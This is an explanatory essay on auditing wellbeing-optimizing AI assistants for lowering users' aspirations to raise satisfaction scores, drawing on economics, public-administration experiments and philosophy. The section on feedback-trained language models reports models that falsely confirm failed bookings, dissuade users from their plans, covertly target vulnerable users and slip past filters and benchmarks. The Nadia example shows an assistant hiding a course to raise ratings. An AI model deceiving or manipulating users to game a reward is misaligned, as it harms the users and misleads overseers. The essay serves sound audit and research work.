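# Detecting aspiration suppression when auditing AI systems that optimize wellbeing

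## Why a rising satisfaction score can hide falling aspirations

Some AI systems learn from how satisfied their users say they are. Developers use the ratings as a reward, so whatever tends to come before high ratings becomes more common. Ratings seem a sensible target for a system meant to improve wellbeing, since people usually know more about their own lives than an outside observer does, but they depend on what people compare their lives with as well as on the lives themselves. A system can therefore raise someone's rating either by helping them get a better job or by leading them to want a worse one.

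Aspiration suppression happens when a system raises people's satisfaction by lowering their aspirations, or the standards they judge by, without improving their situation and in a way that accurate information would not justify. For example, a welder may be holding out for a wage that no employer within reach pays. An assistant that shows him the real wage range will probably lower his aspirations and leave him better off. This is not suppression, because accurate information justifies the change. Philosophers have long debated, under the name of adaptive preference, when wants that have shrunk to fit poor circumstances deserve respect. An auditor, who independently checks what the system does to its users, has to distinguish suppression from both honest advice and real improvement.

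Suppose a public employment service runs a chat assistant that helps job seekers find vacancies, write applications and decide whether to accept an offer. Six months after people sign up, the service asks them to rate their satisfaction with their work situation from 0 to 10. The developers train the assistant to raise this satisfaction score. The service then randomly assigns half of 4,000 new job seekers to this assistant and the other half to the same assistant without the satisfaction training. The second group is the comparison arm, which shows what happens without the satisfaction-trained assistant's influence.

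Suppose the first group averages 7.0 at six months and the comparison group averages 6.5. Because the assistants were randomly assigned and the groups are large, the service can attribute the half-point difference to the training with some confidence, but it still does not know how the training produced it.

### Three routes to the same number

The OECD's guide for statistical offices, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), treats a life-satisfaction answer as a reflective assessment of one's life or some part of it. Such an assessment needs a reference point, the level against which a person judges an outcome as good or bad. *Frustrated Achievers* (2001), by Brookings Institution researchers Carol Graham and Stefano Pettinato, reviews several theories built on this idea. In one of them, Alex Michalos's model, happiness depends on the gap between what people aspire to and what they have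 achieved, and people judge that gap by looking at average people and at their own past.

A small formula is enough to show the consequence:

score = *a* + (*y* − *r*) / *b*

Here *y* is monthly pay, *r* is the reference point for pay, *a* is a person's answer when pay equals the reference point, and *b* is the amount of money that moves the answer by one point. Suppose Ana uses the job assistant and has *a* = 7 and *b* = €200. She earns €1,800 and her reference point is €2,200. The €400 shortfall lowers her answer by two points, to 5. Six months later she answers 7, and any of three changes could explain the rise.

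| | Pay (*y*) | Reference point (*r*) | Answer when pay just meets it (*a*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | €1,800 | €2,200 | 7 | 5 |
| Better conditions | €2,200 | €2,200 | 7 | 7 |
| Lower reference point | €1,800 | €1,800 | 7 | 7 |
| Scale shift | €1,800 | €2,200 | 9 | 7 |

A scale shift is a change in what a person means by a given number. In the bottom row, Ana feels as short of money as before but now says 7 instead of 5, perhaps because she has met people in real distress and keeps the low numbers for them. A change in *b* would also be a scale shift. For example, if it took €400 to move her answer by a point, she would answer 6 with the old shortfall.

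If *b* stays fixed, the change in the score equals the change in *a* plus (the change in *y* minus the change in *r*) divided by *b*. We observe only the change in the score, so we can't tell which of the other three changed. These changes can also occur together and have opposite effects on the score. If Ana's pay falls to €1,700 and her reference point to €1,500, her answer rises three points to 8, although she earns €100 a month less. Real judgments also depend on hours, commutes and bosses, and people don't calculate them with a linear formula, but the same ambiguity arises whenever people answer by comparing their situation with a standard that can move.

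In *Easterlin-types and Frustrated Achievers*, a study of British survey data, Becchetti, Corrado and Rossetti (2008) assume that each person has private thresholds for turning felt satisfaction into a reported number. This is one reason to trust a change in one person's answers over time more than a difference between two people's answers, but only if that person's thresholds stay the same.

### Wanting, predicting and feeling owed

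A commuter is waiting for the 8:10 bus. From experience, she thinks it will come at 8:20. This is a predictive expectation, a belief about what will happen. She also thinks it should come at 8:10, because the company printed that time on the sign. This is a normative expectation, a belief about what should happen or what somebody owes her. She wants a bus every five minutes and has started writing to the council about it. This is an aspiration, something a person wants and considers worth trying for. When the bus comes at 8:15, she is pleased because her reference point this morning is her own prediction, but the man beside her is annoyed because he is judging the bus by the time on the sign.

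So the four can move separately, and any of the other three can serve as the reference point. In a job search, this distinguishes honest advice from suppression. If the assistant correctly tells a bookkeeper that applicants in her town usually need four months to find a post, it changes her prediction, but she can still think that twenty years of experience ought to earn her more than the first offer, and still try for it. If the assistant leads her to think that better pay is not for people like her, it lowers her aspiration, and probably her sense of what she is owed, without teaching her anything about the labor market.

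People's reference points depend largely on those around them. Graham and Pettinato describe the sociologist Robert Merton's analysis of American soldiers, which found that infantrymen, whose comrades were rarely promoted, were more satisfied than men in the air force, where promotion was normal and even those who had been promoted often felt held back. Reference points can also fall in hard times. Graham and Pettinato cite research by Branko Milanovic and Branko Jovanovic showing that Russians' estimates of the minimum a family needs to live on fell between 1993 and 1996. By the end of that period, the estimates had fallen nearly to the official minimum, which had started well below them and had not changed.

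### The evidence from Peru and Russia

Graham and Pettinato's study found a large gap between reported and measured progress, though mostly in the direction opposite to the one that worries an auditor. They worked with the survey firm Instituto Cuánto on a panel that followed the same 500 households in Peru over time. They measured each household's change in spending from 1991 to 2000, in constant prices and adjusted for household size. In 2000, interviewers asked the households to compare their economic situation with that of 10 to 15 years earlier, on a five-step scale from much worse to much better.

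Spending had risen by 30% or more in 58% of the households. Of these, 44% said they were worse off and only 30% said they were better off. Over most of the range, the answers hardly followed spending. Among households whose spending had at least doubled, 43% said they were worse off, compared with 45% of those whose spending had changed by less than 30% in either direction. The share was higher, at 55%, among households whose spending had fallen by 30% or more, though 23% of these said they were better off.

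The Russian data covered more than 2,000 households from 1995 to 1998 and measured income instead of spending. Among people whose income had at least doubled, 72% gave a negative assessment, almost the same share as among those who had lost income (76%). Graham and Pettinato call people who gain but report decline "frustrated achievers".

The paper's main explanation is that reference points rise with income. People who move up start comparing themselves with the rich, at home or abroad, instead of their old neighbors. In Peru, only 9% of the frustrated achievers thought they had done better than the rest of the country, compared with 20% of the other gainers. This is only weak support for the explanation, because someone in a gloomy mood will answer every such question gloomily, and the paper states that the direction of causation is unknown.

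They offer other explanations too, but not all of them hold in both countries. In Russia the frustrated achievers had less stable incomes than other gainers, so they had reason to doubt that a gain would last. In Peru their incomes were slightly steadier than those of other gainers. People without a regular wage may also misremember what they used to earn. Housing is easier to remember, and 44% of Peruvian households said theirs had improved, while 14% said it was worse. The frustrated achievers in Peru were also about seven years older on average. Urban Peruvians gave more extreme answers than rural ones. Among gainers, 49% of those in cities rated their progress negatively, compared with 20% of those in rural areas, who mostly said "the same".

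Families who said they were worse off may have been right. The Peruvian question covered the years since the late 1980s, but most households' spending records began in 1991. A family could have gained 30% since 1991 and still be poorer than in 1987. However, an earlier survey from 1998 gives reason to doubt this explanation. Its sample was smaller, but its records went back to 1985, and the mismatch was even wider.

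(Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "The timing is unlikely to be the whole story, however: in an earlier survey from 1998, with a smaller sample but records going back to 1985, the mismatch was wider still.")

In a later study of Britain, Becchetti and colleagues looked at yearly changes between 1991 and 2005 and found that income rose while life satisfaction fell in 17.5% of them. But when they modeled how each person's satisfaction responded to income over the years, only about 2% of people fell into a group for whom the link was negative. Most of the raw mismatches therefore seem to come from other events in people's lives, or from noise. An auditor who counted users whose income and satisfaction had moved in opposite directions would badly overestimate the problem.

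### Happy peasants

The reverse pattern, in which people in poor conditions report high satisfaction, is closer to aspiration suppression. Graham calls it the "happy peasant" problem. In Brookings' *Happy Peasants and Miserable Millionaires*, she notes that Afghans report being as happy as Latin Americans, and that Kenyans are as satisfied with their health care as Americans are with theirs. A poor person's high rating may come from low expectations or a naturally cheerful character, and the rating alone is not enough to tell which. She worries that people who adapt to bad conditions may collectively put up with them. In remarks on a World Bank blog, she describes people who are happy because "they have no alternative vision".

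Graham's study with Pettinato offers little evidence about people who feel better off after large losses. Only about 14 of the 500 Peruvian households had lost 30% or more and still called themselves better off, and there were very few such households in Russia. In an American example from Graham's article, average happiness fell from 6.94 to 6.19 on an 11-point scale during the financial crisis of 2008. By June 2009 it had risen to 7.15, above its starting level, although living standards were still lower. Lower expectations about living standards don't easily explain this rise, because Americans' satisfaction with their living standards also remained lower. Graham attributes the recovery to the end of the uncertainty.

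*Happy Peasants and Frustrated Achievers?* (Graham and Nikolova, 2013) points out that an open question about happiness lets people answer about either their daily mood or their life as a whole. Poor people who have adapted to hardship may answer about their mood, while upwardly mobile people may answer about their life as a whole. That would be closer to a difference in how they use the scale than to a difference in their standards.

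None of these studies directly observed aspirations falling. The Peruvian questionnaire included questions about how much more income would satisfy the household and whether it had met the economic expectations it held ten years before, but Graham and Pettinato report no results from either question. They infer that the reference point moved because spending and answers diverged, but faulty memory or a scale shift could produce the same gap. In a later paper with the same main title, *Frustrated Achievers*, Zang and de Graaf still describe the relative-income explanation as a hypothesis. The evidence that aspirations matter to the score is more direct. In *The role of income aspirations in individual happiness*, Stutzer (2004) found that people with higher income aspirations reported lower satisfaction.

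### How training could find the cheap route

The assistant can learn to lower users' aspirations even if nobody at the employment service intends it. Early in training, it sometimes urges users to hold out for a better offer and sometimes remarks that most people with their record take the first job that comes. When the satisfaction scores arrive six months later, training makes the kinds of message that preceded high scores more likely. The reward doesn't depend on whether *y* went up or *r* went down. Raising *y* is much harder, because better pay depends on employers, months of effort and luck, while a remark about what is realistic fits into any conversation. If such remarks raise the average score even slightly, training on thousands of conversations can make them routine, and a developer who reads them may think they are merely tactful and sensible.

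Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the general pressure behind this. The outcomes that matter for wellbeing arrive late and are hard to observe, so training drifts toward whatever signal is plentiful, which for most chat assistants is approval of the latest reply. They propose, among other remedies, asking users again days or weeks later and training on the answers where researchers have validated them. The job assistant's six-month rating is a similar signal. It would penalize an assistant that pleases people briefly and leaves them worse off, but it wouldn't stop the reference point from moving. It could even strengthen the assistant's incentive to lower users' hopes. Flattery raises hopes, and users whose hopes are disappointed give lower ratings after six months, while users who hoped for little already have what they wanted and give higher ones.

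Anderson and colleagues gather evidence that deployed assistants endorse users' questionable framings far more often than people do, that users readily follow the assistants' advice without gaining in wellbeing, and that flattering models make users more dependent. They report no case of a deployed system raising satisfaction by lowering users' aspirations. The lack of a reported case is weak evidence of safety, because they also note that platforms rarely learn how a conversation later affected the user's life, and only someone who had measured the user's aspirations beforehand could tell that they had fallen.

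## How much satisfaction rises when expectations fall

An auditor who suspects the job assistant of lowering its users' aspirations needs a rough estimate of how much this could raise the satisfaction score. If it could raise the score by only a tenth of a point, most of the half-point gap between the two groups of job seekers must come from something else. Stutzer used Swiss data to estimate the effect for one aspiration, the income a household wants.

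Between 1992 and 1994, interviewers in Switzerland asked people to rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10 and to name the monthly household income they would call sufficient. Stutzer used the answers of 4,462 people to estimate this equation:

satisfaction = constant + 0.426 × ln(income) − 0.384 × ln(sufficient income) + effects of age, health, work and household

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so equal percentage changes in an income go with equal changes in the expected score. If two people are alike in everything else, including income, but one names a sufficient income twice as high, that person's expected score is 0.384 × ln 2 = 0.266 points lower. If one instead names a figure 20% lower, that person's expected score is −0.384 × ln 0.8 = 0.086 points higher. An income about 22% higher would go with the same gain.

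The two coefficients are almost equal in size and opposite in sign. When Stutzer separated the effect of income from the effect of the gap between the two incomes, the effect of income was only 0.042, which he could not distinguish from zero. This fits the idea that people judge what they have by its distance from a reference point. But the distance matters much less here than in Ana's invented example, where lowering her reference point from €2,200 to €1,800 raised her satisfaction by two points. The Swiss coefficient implies a rise of 0.08 points for the same change.

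Satisfaction scores in the survey had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) of 1.69. A difference of 0.09 points is about a twentieth of that, and a comparison of two groups of 2,000 people would fail to detect it more often than not. The fall in aspirations behind it, a fifth of the average sufficient income, would be far easier to detect. It amounts to 884 francs, nearly half a standard deviation of the answers about sufficient income. An auditor therefore has good reason to ask people about their aspirations before looking for signs of them in satisfaction scores.

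At this rate, sufficient incomes would have to fall by 73% to produce the whole half-point gap between the two groups of job seekers. Pay aspirations may affect people's satisfaction with their work situation more than their satisfaction with life, but the effect would have to be about six times as large for a 20% fall to explain the gap.

Lower aspirations could also raise scores by changing what people do. In the same regression, unemployed people score 1.5 points below otherwise similar employed people with the same household income. Someone who wants less may take the first job offer and so be employed at six months instead of still looking. If this happened to six more users in every hundred, the average score would rise by another 0.09 points. Some of the six might have found better jobs by waiting, but an auditor who checked only whether people were employed at six months would count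 them all as successes.

"Sufficient" income is also an imperfect proxy for what people want. The average household had 5,653 francs a month and the average sufficient income was 4,422, so the typical respondent already had more than they considered sufficient. Stutzer argues that this doesn't matter as long as the answers rise and fall with people's true aspirations. But it is still unclear how job seekers would respond, since many of them have less than they consider sufficient.

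### Why the Swiss figure may not be causal

The equation compares different people at one time and doesn't follow anyone whose aspirations fell. Unhappy people may name a higher income because they think more money would cheer them up. A neurotic temperament may both raise a person's aspirations and lower their satisfaction. Stutzer discusses both possibilities, but differences in need could also explain why people with higher aspirations are less satisfied. For example, a couple who pay for a disabled son's care might name a higher sufficient income than their neighbors and be less satisfied. Persuading them to name a lower figure wouldn't reduce their expenses.

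In one of two checks, Stutzer dropped the 137 people who rated their lives below 5, in case they had exaggerated their aspirations. The coefficient shrank from −0.384 to −0.222. It would probably have shrunk somewhat even if no one had exaggerated, because removing the lowest scores leaves less variation in satisfaction to explain.

The other check uses instrumental variables. An instrumental variable shifts the supposed cause, here aspirations, but has no other connection with the outcome, here satisfaction. Stutzer used the average income in each person's community and the share of rich taxpayers there, since people with richer neighbors name higher sufficient incomes. He predicted people's aspirations from these two measures and then estimated whether higher predicted aspirations went with lower satisfaction. In another version, he let the influence of neighbors' incomes depend on whether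 people had contact with their neighbors. The table converts each coefficient into the gain in satisfaction that goes with a 20% lower sufficient income, with approximate ranges calculated from his t-values.

| Estimate | Coefficient | Gain in points | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,462 people | −0.384 | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| Without the 137 least satisfied | −0.222 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.09 |
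| Instruments: community incomes | −1.661 | 0.37 | −0.01 to 0.75 |
| Instruments: community incomes and contact with neighbors | −1.172 | 0.26 | −0.06 to 0.58 |

The instrumental estimates are larger, but they are too imprecise to rule out no effect. They may also be biased, because housing and services often cost more in rich communities, and high prices could lower satisfaction directly. Stutzer acknowledges that the instruments may be weak or directly related to satisfaction.

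He gets a much more precise estimate, about −0.46, from a model in which only the gap between sufficient and actual income matters and which uses household income as a further instrument. This adds little confirmation, because the precision comes from the familiar link between income and satisfaction, which the model assumes works entirely through the gap. In his data, people with 10% more income name a sufficient income only about 4% higher, so the log gap shrinks by 0.584 for each one-unit rise in log income. Without aspirations in the equation, the coefficient on income is 0.267. Dividing 0.267 by 0.584 gives 0.457, almost the size of the new estimate.

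The same survey suggests that aspirations are slow to fall. People who had once been much better off named a sufficient income about 14% higher than others with the same present income, while people who had been much worse off named one only 4% lower. If people raise their aspirations more readily than they lower them, a 20% fall in six months is a lot for an assistant to cause. Job seekers who are unsure what to aim for may be easier to influence, though.

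### Experiments that lower expectations

Researchers in public administration have come closer to testing what happens when somebody deliberately lowers expectations. Their main theory is the expectancy-disconfirmation model, in which people judge a service partly by comparing it with what they expected. Disconfirmation is the difference between the two. A resident who expects filthy streets and finds a little litter should be more satisfied than a neighbor who expected spotless ones and finds the same litter. In its simplest form, the model is:

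satisfaction = *c* + *pP* + *eE* + *d*(*P* − *E*)

*P* is the performance a person perceives and *E* is what they expected. The constant *c* is a baseline, *p* is the direct effect of performance, *d* is the effect of disconfirmation, and *e* is the direct effect of expectations. For example, people who expect good service may judge it more favorably. Lowering *E* by one unit changes satisfaction by *d* − *e*. Lower expectations therefore raise satisfaction only if *d* is larger than *e*, so the model is compatible with the view that low expectations do harm.

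In *Expectations, performance, and citizen satisfaction with urban services*, Van Ryzin (2004) used a survey of New York City residents and found that disconfirmation, the gap between the service people expect and the service they perceive, played a fundamental role in satisfaction. He still suggested that city managers should promote high expectations as well as good services.

Surveys of this kind have the same weakness as the Swiss study, because people bring their own expectations to the interview. Van Ryzin tried to avoid this problem in *Citizen expectations and government performance*, an experiment on about 1,000 people. Half read a statement from an official of an invented city, warning that budget cuts would leave the streets dirtier. The other half read a promise to keep up the usual standards. Everyone then saw a photograph of a street in the city, either almost clean or slightly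 littered. The statements changed expectations by 0.86 points on a seven-point scale, but only the photographs made a significant difference to satisfaction.

Van Ryzin thinks earlier surveys exaggerated the role of expectations. People with a favorable view of government tend to expect more from it and to rate its work more highly, so researchers can mistake this general attitude for an effect of expectations. When he used only the differences in expectations that the random statements created, the correlation between expectations and perceived performance disappeared.

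In *Reconsidering the expectancy disconfirmation model. Three experimental replications*, Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu (2017) repeated the experiment with 309 American online workers. Those who read the optimistic statement were slightly more satisfied, the opposite of what a manager who plays down expectations would want. The result was similar when 173 others saw more extreme statements and photographs. Another 165 people saw the photograph first and then a statement that the city had supposedly released two months earlier. Among those who had seen the clean street, average satisfaction was 5.71 out of 7 after the optimistic statement and 3.83 after the gloomy one. Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu suspect that people used the statement as an anchor when they thought back to the street, and they advise officials not to lower expectations deliberately.

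They also argue that disconfirmation would make the effect of performance depend on expectations, and they take the absence of such an interaction in the first two experiments as evidence against disconfirmation. This inference is too strong, because in the formula above a lower *E* adds the same amount to satisfaction however clean the street is, so disconfirmation could be at work without any interaction. The experiments do give the net effect, *d* − *e*, which is what matters to an auditor, and it was close to zero or negative.

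Experiments have produced different results. Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu describe a 2011 study in which James used statements about excellent or poor performance to influence people's normative expectations of a service, meaning their views about what they are owed. He found that higher expectations went with slightly lower satisfaction. Aspiration suppression depends on an effect in this direction, and normative expectations are closer to aspirations than predictions about litter are.

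In *Citizen Satisfaction. Testing Basic Propositions of the Expectation-Disconfirmation Theory* (2014), Andersen and Larsen report preliminary results from experiments with more than 1,400 parents of primary school children. Lowering the parents' expectations did not always raise their satisfaction. Describing the organization's finances differently also changed how parents said they had experienced the service in the past.

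Chen, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *A replication of "an experimental test of the expectancy-disconfirmation theory"*, repeated Van Ryzin's experiment in Hong Kong and Shenzhen and reported support for both his findings and the model. This may be less contradictory than it seems because, according to Grimmelikhuijsen and Porumbescu, a conventional regression on Van Ryzin's data confirmed the links in the model, while a comparison of the randomly assigned groups did not confirm the effects of expectations and disconfirmation. A replication can therefore reproduce his results without settling the dispute.

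These experiments mostly measure reactions within minutes, whereas the job assistant's reward arrives after six months. Favero, Walker and Zhang (2025), in *A dynamic study of citizen satisfaction*, surveyed the same 654 people in Hong Kong four times. Expectations influenced satisfaction, but their explanatory power could be "relatively modest and temporary". If aspirations behave the same way, one discouraging conversation in the first week would have little effect on a rating six months later. However, an assistant can repeat its message every week, while the street experiments used a single statement.

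They also changed predictions about an imaginary city, not readers' hopes for themselves. A job seeker who is told to forget about management has to give something up, and she may resent it or feel relieved. The experiment that showed the photograph first suggests that an assistant might also raise a user's rating without lowering her aspirations, by waiting until she has accepted a job and then describing it as the kind people hope for. An auditor who looked only for falling aspirations would miss this.

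### Language models trained on user feedback

An average effect near zero in a survey experiment is weak reassurance about a trained system. An official writing a press release makes one guess about what will please people, but a system can learn during training what works with each kind of user, so it may learn to lower expectations only where doing so raises satisfaction.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test, which mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model by today's standards. In each round of training, the model talked to simulated users and was rewarded according to their thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which another language model supplied. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already been through safety training and initially behaved well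 in most settings.

In one setting, simulated users asked the assistant to book a ticket, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the assistant mentioned it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to put users off the trip instead, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" This is the closest the experiments come to aspiration suppression, because the user wanted something the assistant couldn't deliver and the assistant gave them reasons to stop wanting it. Williams and colleagues did not measure whether the users' wishes changed, and since the users were simulated, none of them lost a real trip.

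They then had a separate model remove training conversations that it judged harmful. The assistant no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. A doubt about the weather could be sensible advice, so it is harder to recognize as wrong than a false confirmation. A developer who screened the job assistant's training data for lies might similarly eliminate the false promises but end up with more remarks about being realistic.

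Averages could also hide the damage. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot therapist on users of whom only 2% were likely to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of them and encouraged their harmful plans, while treating the others properly. Suppose the job assistant did something similar to 40 of its 2,000 users. If each of the 40 became one point more satisfied, average satisfaction across all 2,000 would rise by 0.02 points. If the pay they hoped for fell by half, the average aspiration would fall by about 1%. An auditor who compared only the averages would miss both changes, so the audit also needs to check individual users' records.

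Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were not much help, because the trained models often scored no worse on them than the original, and in the 2% case the difference disappeared. When the models wrote out their reasoning before replying, they almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. If the job assistant writes in its reasoning that modest goals will protect a user from disappointment, an auditor should not treat this as evidence that they will.

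These results don't show how easily training could produce the same strategy in a real employment service. The simulated users gave their ratings within one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues extended the conversations to as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase significantly. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. A six-month rating also carries a much weaker signal than an immediate reaction to a failed booking. If a discouraging style of advice adds only 0.09 points, training, like an audit, requires data from thousands of users to distinguish its effect from chance.

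None of these studies lowered real people's aspirations while holding their circumstances fixed and then measured their satisfaction months later. An auditor can therefore use the figure of 0.09 points to plan an audit but not to correct its result. If the job assistant's users came to want 20% less pay than the comparison group, the auditor could not subtract 0.09 from the half-point gap and count the rest as genuine improvement.

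## Deciding in advance what counts as suppression

Suppose that after six months, users of the satisfaction-trained assistant want 20% less pay than the comparison group. The auditor can attribute the fall to the training, but it may still be harmless. The assistant may have taught people what local employers really pay. It may have helped a roofer with ruined knees to stop missing a trade he can't go back to. Or it may have led a sales manager to think about what she wanted and choose to train as a nursery teacher, for less pay. Any of these changes would lower average pay aspirations and could raise satisfaction.

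Before seeing the results, the auditor has to decide how to tell such changes from suppression. Otherwise, a service that has paid for the assistant can call any fall in aspirations realism, and a critic can call the same fall manipulation. Even a neutral auditor can go wrong by trying one definition after another. If the assistant did no harm and each of five independent definitions had a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 23% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). The chance would be lower if the definitions overlapped, but still above 5%.

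### What is wrong with an adapted want

The philosopher Jon Elster named adaptive preferences and illustrated them with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (2010 online edition), he uses the fox to argue against utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if he gets no grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was sure he would get none, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him. For the same reason, a user's high rating can't show that an assistant served the user well if the assistant shaped what the user wanted. An auditor who follows Elster would ask whether users stopped wanting something because it seemed unavailable.

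An auditor who asked only that question would count the roofer's sensible coping as suppression. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, argues that it sometimes seems right to satisfy people by changing their preferences instead of the facts. Elster also accepts what he calls character planning, in which people knowingly shape their wants to fit what they can have. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never clearly separates character planning from adaptive preference formation, and proposes to distinguish them by whether the influence is covert. An influence is covert if it could not explain a person's preference once she knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. They think they want it because it is delicious. If they learn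 about the advertisements, they may find their own reasons for wanting ice cream or come to see the desire as an unwanted craving, but either way the advertisements no longer explain their preference.

Colburn accepts some influences that people don't notice, since hardly anyone consciously decides to be hungry. An auditor can adapt his test by asking whether the advice would still work if the assistant stated its purpose. For example, very few job seekers would lower their hopes if the assistant told them it wanted this because people who hope for less give it higher ratings.

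The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum look at capabilities, meaning what people are really able to do and be. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She starts from a list of central capabilities, many of which people have often preferred not to grant women. An auditor taking this approach would ask which jobs and training a user could take up, whatever she now says she wants.

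Serene Khader objects to treating people with adaptive preferences as lacking autonomy. She defines these preferences as ones that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people form in conditions that don't favor flourishing, and that we believe people might change after scrutiny and in better conditions (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*). She also warns outsiders against misreading choices. A woman who takes a bad job to pay the rent may still want a good one. A father who accepts lower pay to work near his son's school has traded one good for another, and someone with an unfamiliar way of life may not be deprived. An auditor therefore can't infer people's aspirations from the jobs they accept.

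Some philosophers defend adaptive preferences more broadly. Most of us want things partly because they were available, and such preferences can be rational. On this view, whether a change in aims counts as suppression depends on the person's own appraisal, so the auditor would ask whether she endorses the new aim after thinking it over.

These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Nadia worked abroad as a laboratory technician and wants the same work here, which pays about €2,400 a month. Employers won't accept her diploma until she has taken an eight-month course, which the employment service pays for. The assistant tells her that recognition is a long process and that many people in her position are happier once they stop chasing their old job. It doesn't mention the course. Nadia takes a care-home job that pays €1,900. After six months she rates her work situation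 8 and says that laboratory work was dull anyway.

| Account | Question for the auditor | Verdict on Nadia's change |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Did she stop wanting laboratory work because it seemed closed to her? | Suspect, since she now runs down what she gave up |
| Colburn | Would the advice have worked with its purpose stated? | Suspect, if she would have resisted advice that she knew was meant to raise ratings |
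| Sen and Nussbaum | Could she really become a technician here? | Suspect, since she can't choose a course she has never heard of |
| Khader | Is her new aim compatible with basic flourishing? | Acceptable, if the care-home job gives her a decent life |
| Reflective endorsement | Does she stand by her new aim when she thinks it over? | Acceptable, if she does |

More data about Nadia would not remove this disagreement, because the accounts differ on what is objectionable. The auditor has to choose between them. The purpose of the audit is to judge the assistant's conduct rather than Nadia's life, so how her aim changed matters more than whether her resulting situation is tolerable.

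### Four questions about each change

A working test can ask:

1. Was the information accurate and complete?
2. Was the better option really out of reach?
3. Did the system gain in score from the change?
4. Would the person endorse the influence once told of it?

Accuracy is the easiest of these to check, but true statements can still mislead. For example, recognition may well take a long time, and some people may well be happier after giving up. Completeness needs a limit, because no adviser mentions everything. The criteria could require the assistant to mention any option that a competent human adviser would raise with the same person, and advisers could write down those options before anyone reads the conversations. Facts about pay can correct Nadia's prediction of what she will earn, but they don't show that she deserves less.

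The auditor needs a threshold for deciding whether an option is within reach. A job that Nadia has a 5% chance of getting may look out of reach, but ten such applications give her a 40% chance of at least one offer, if the chances are independent. The criteria might count an option as within reach if at least one in ten similar people who try for it succeed within a year. That estimate should come from people the assistant has not influenced, because users it talks out of applying get no offers, which makes the discouragement look correct. The service can also close an option itself. If it stops paying for the course, telling Nadia to forget the laboratory becomes more accurate, but someone still has to answer for the decision to stop paying.

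Auditors can only assess whether the system gained from a kind of advice by looking at many users who received it, since nobody can observe the rating Nadia would have given after different advice. A gain is only a reason for suspicion, because honest help raises ratings too. Finding no gain proves little, since, judging by the Swiss data, a real one could be too small for the audit to detect.

Endorsement can mislead because the assistant may have shaped the person who now judges it. Colburn describes Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband, who doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. If someone trained her out of them, she would approve, but her approval would come from the same upbringing. People may also misremember what they used to want. Wells and Iyengar (2005), in *Positive Illusions*, followed graduating students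 through year-long job searches and found that they maintained the illusion that their preferences were consistent. A user who wrongly believes she never wanted laboratory work won't object to the assistant's influence because she won't notice it.

The auditor can reduce both problems by also putting the question to new job seekers before they use the assistant, as well as to those it has advised. The question should be about the influence rather than the result, because "Are you happy in the care home?" invites Nadia to defend her life. If the audit has shown that the assistant leaves out the course because people who hear of it give lower ratings, the auditor should tell her this and then ask whether she accepts advice given in that way. An informed yes can be valid. Colburn mentions someone who fails to change his own wants and deliberately hands himself over to an expert in covert persuasion.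 He decided to have the methods used on him, even though they stay hidden from him.

If a piece of advice does badly on all four questions, the auditor can treat it as suppression, subject to the rule that later combines this judgment with the measurements. Most cases will be mixed, so before opening the real data, the auditor should invent a few dozen cases, have two people classify them separately, and reword the criteria wherever the two disagree.

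### Lowering expectations openly

For decades, employers have tested an honest way of lowering expectations, the realistic job preview, which tells candidates or new staff about the bad sides of a job as well as the good. QIC-WD's *Realistic Job Previews*, a 2020 research summary for child-welfare employers, covers field experiments that randomly assigned some people to see a preview. Previews lowered new hires' expectations and made the employer look less attractive but more honest. They improved retention only slightly. Phillips's *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes*, a 1998 meta-analysis of 40 studies, also links previews to lower expectations and lower turnover.

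According to QIC-WD, a 2011 meta-analysis by Earnest, Allen and Landis suggests that job previews work because new staff who think the employer has been honest with them conclude that it cares about them. Early reviewers had thought that previews worked because people who expect less are harder to disappoint. The meta-analysis used path analysis, which fits a chain of associations across many studies, so it can't show what causes the effect. But if its explanation is right, an assistant doesn't have to hide its purpose to get the benefit of frank advice.

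A good preview does well on accuracy and endorsement even though the employer gains from it, so a gain alone doesn't show that the job assistant is suppressing aspirations. The auditor's criteria should also count a fact as missing if the assistant had it but mentioned it only after the user had decided. For example, QIC-WD suggests that employers short of applicants could give the preview after hiring, so that it doesn't put people off. A new employee then gets accurate information too late to affect her decision to accept.

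Job seekers also often need to hear bad news. *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects* (Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa, 2021) used two surveys that followed unemployed people over time to compare their stated chances of finding work with what happened. The stated chances predicted success well, but they were too high on average, especially among the long-term unemployed, and people did not lower them as they stayed out of work. *The Association between Job-Finding Expectations and Success*, an NBER digest of the study, reports that overoptimism explains about 10% of long-term unemployment. That estimate comes from a model of job search, not from an experiment that corrected people's beliefs. Still, it is a reason for the auditor not to treat every fall in expectations as damage.

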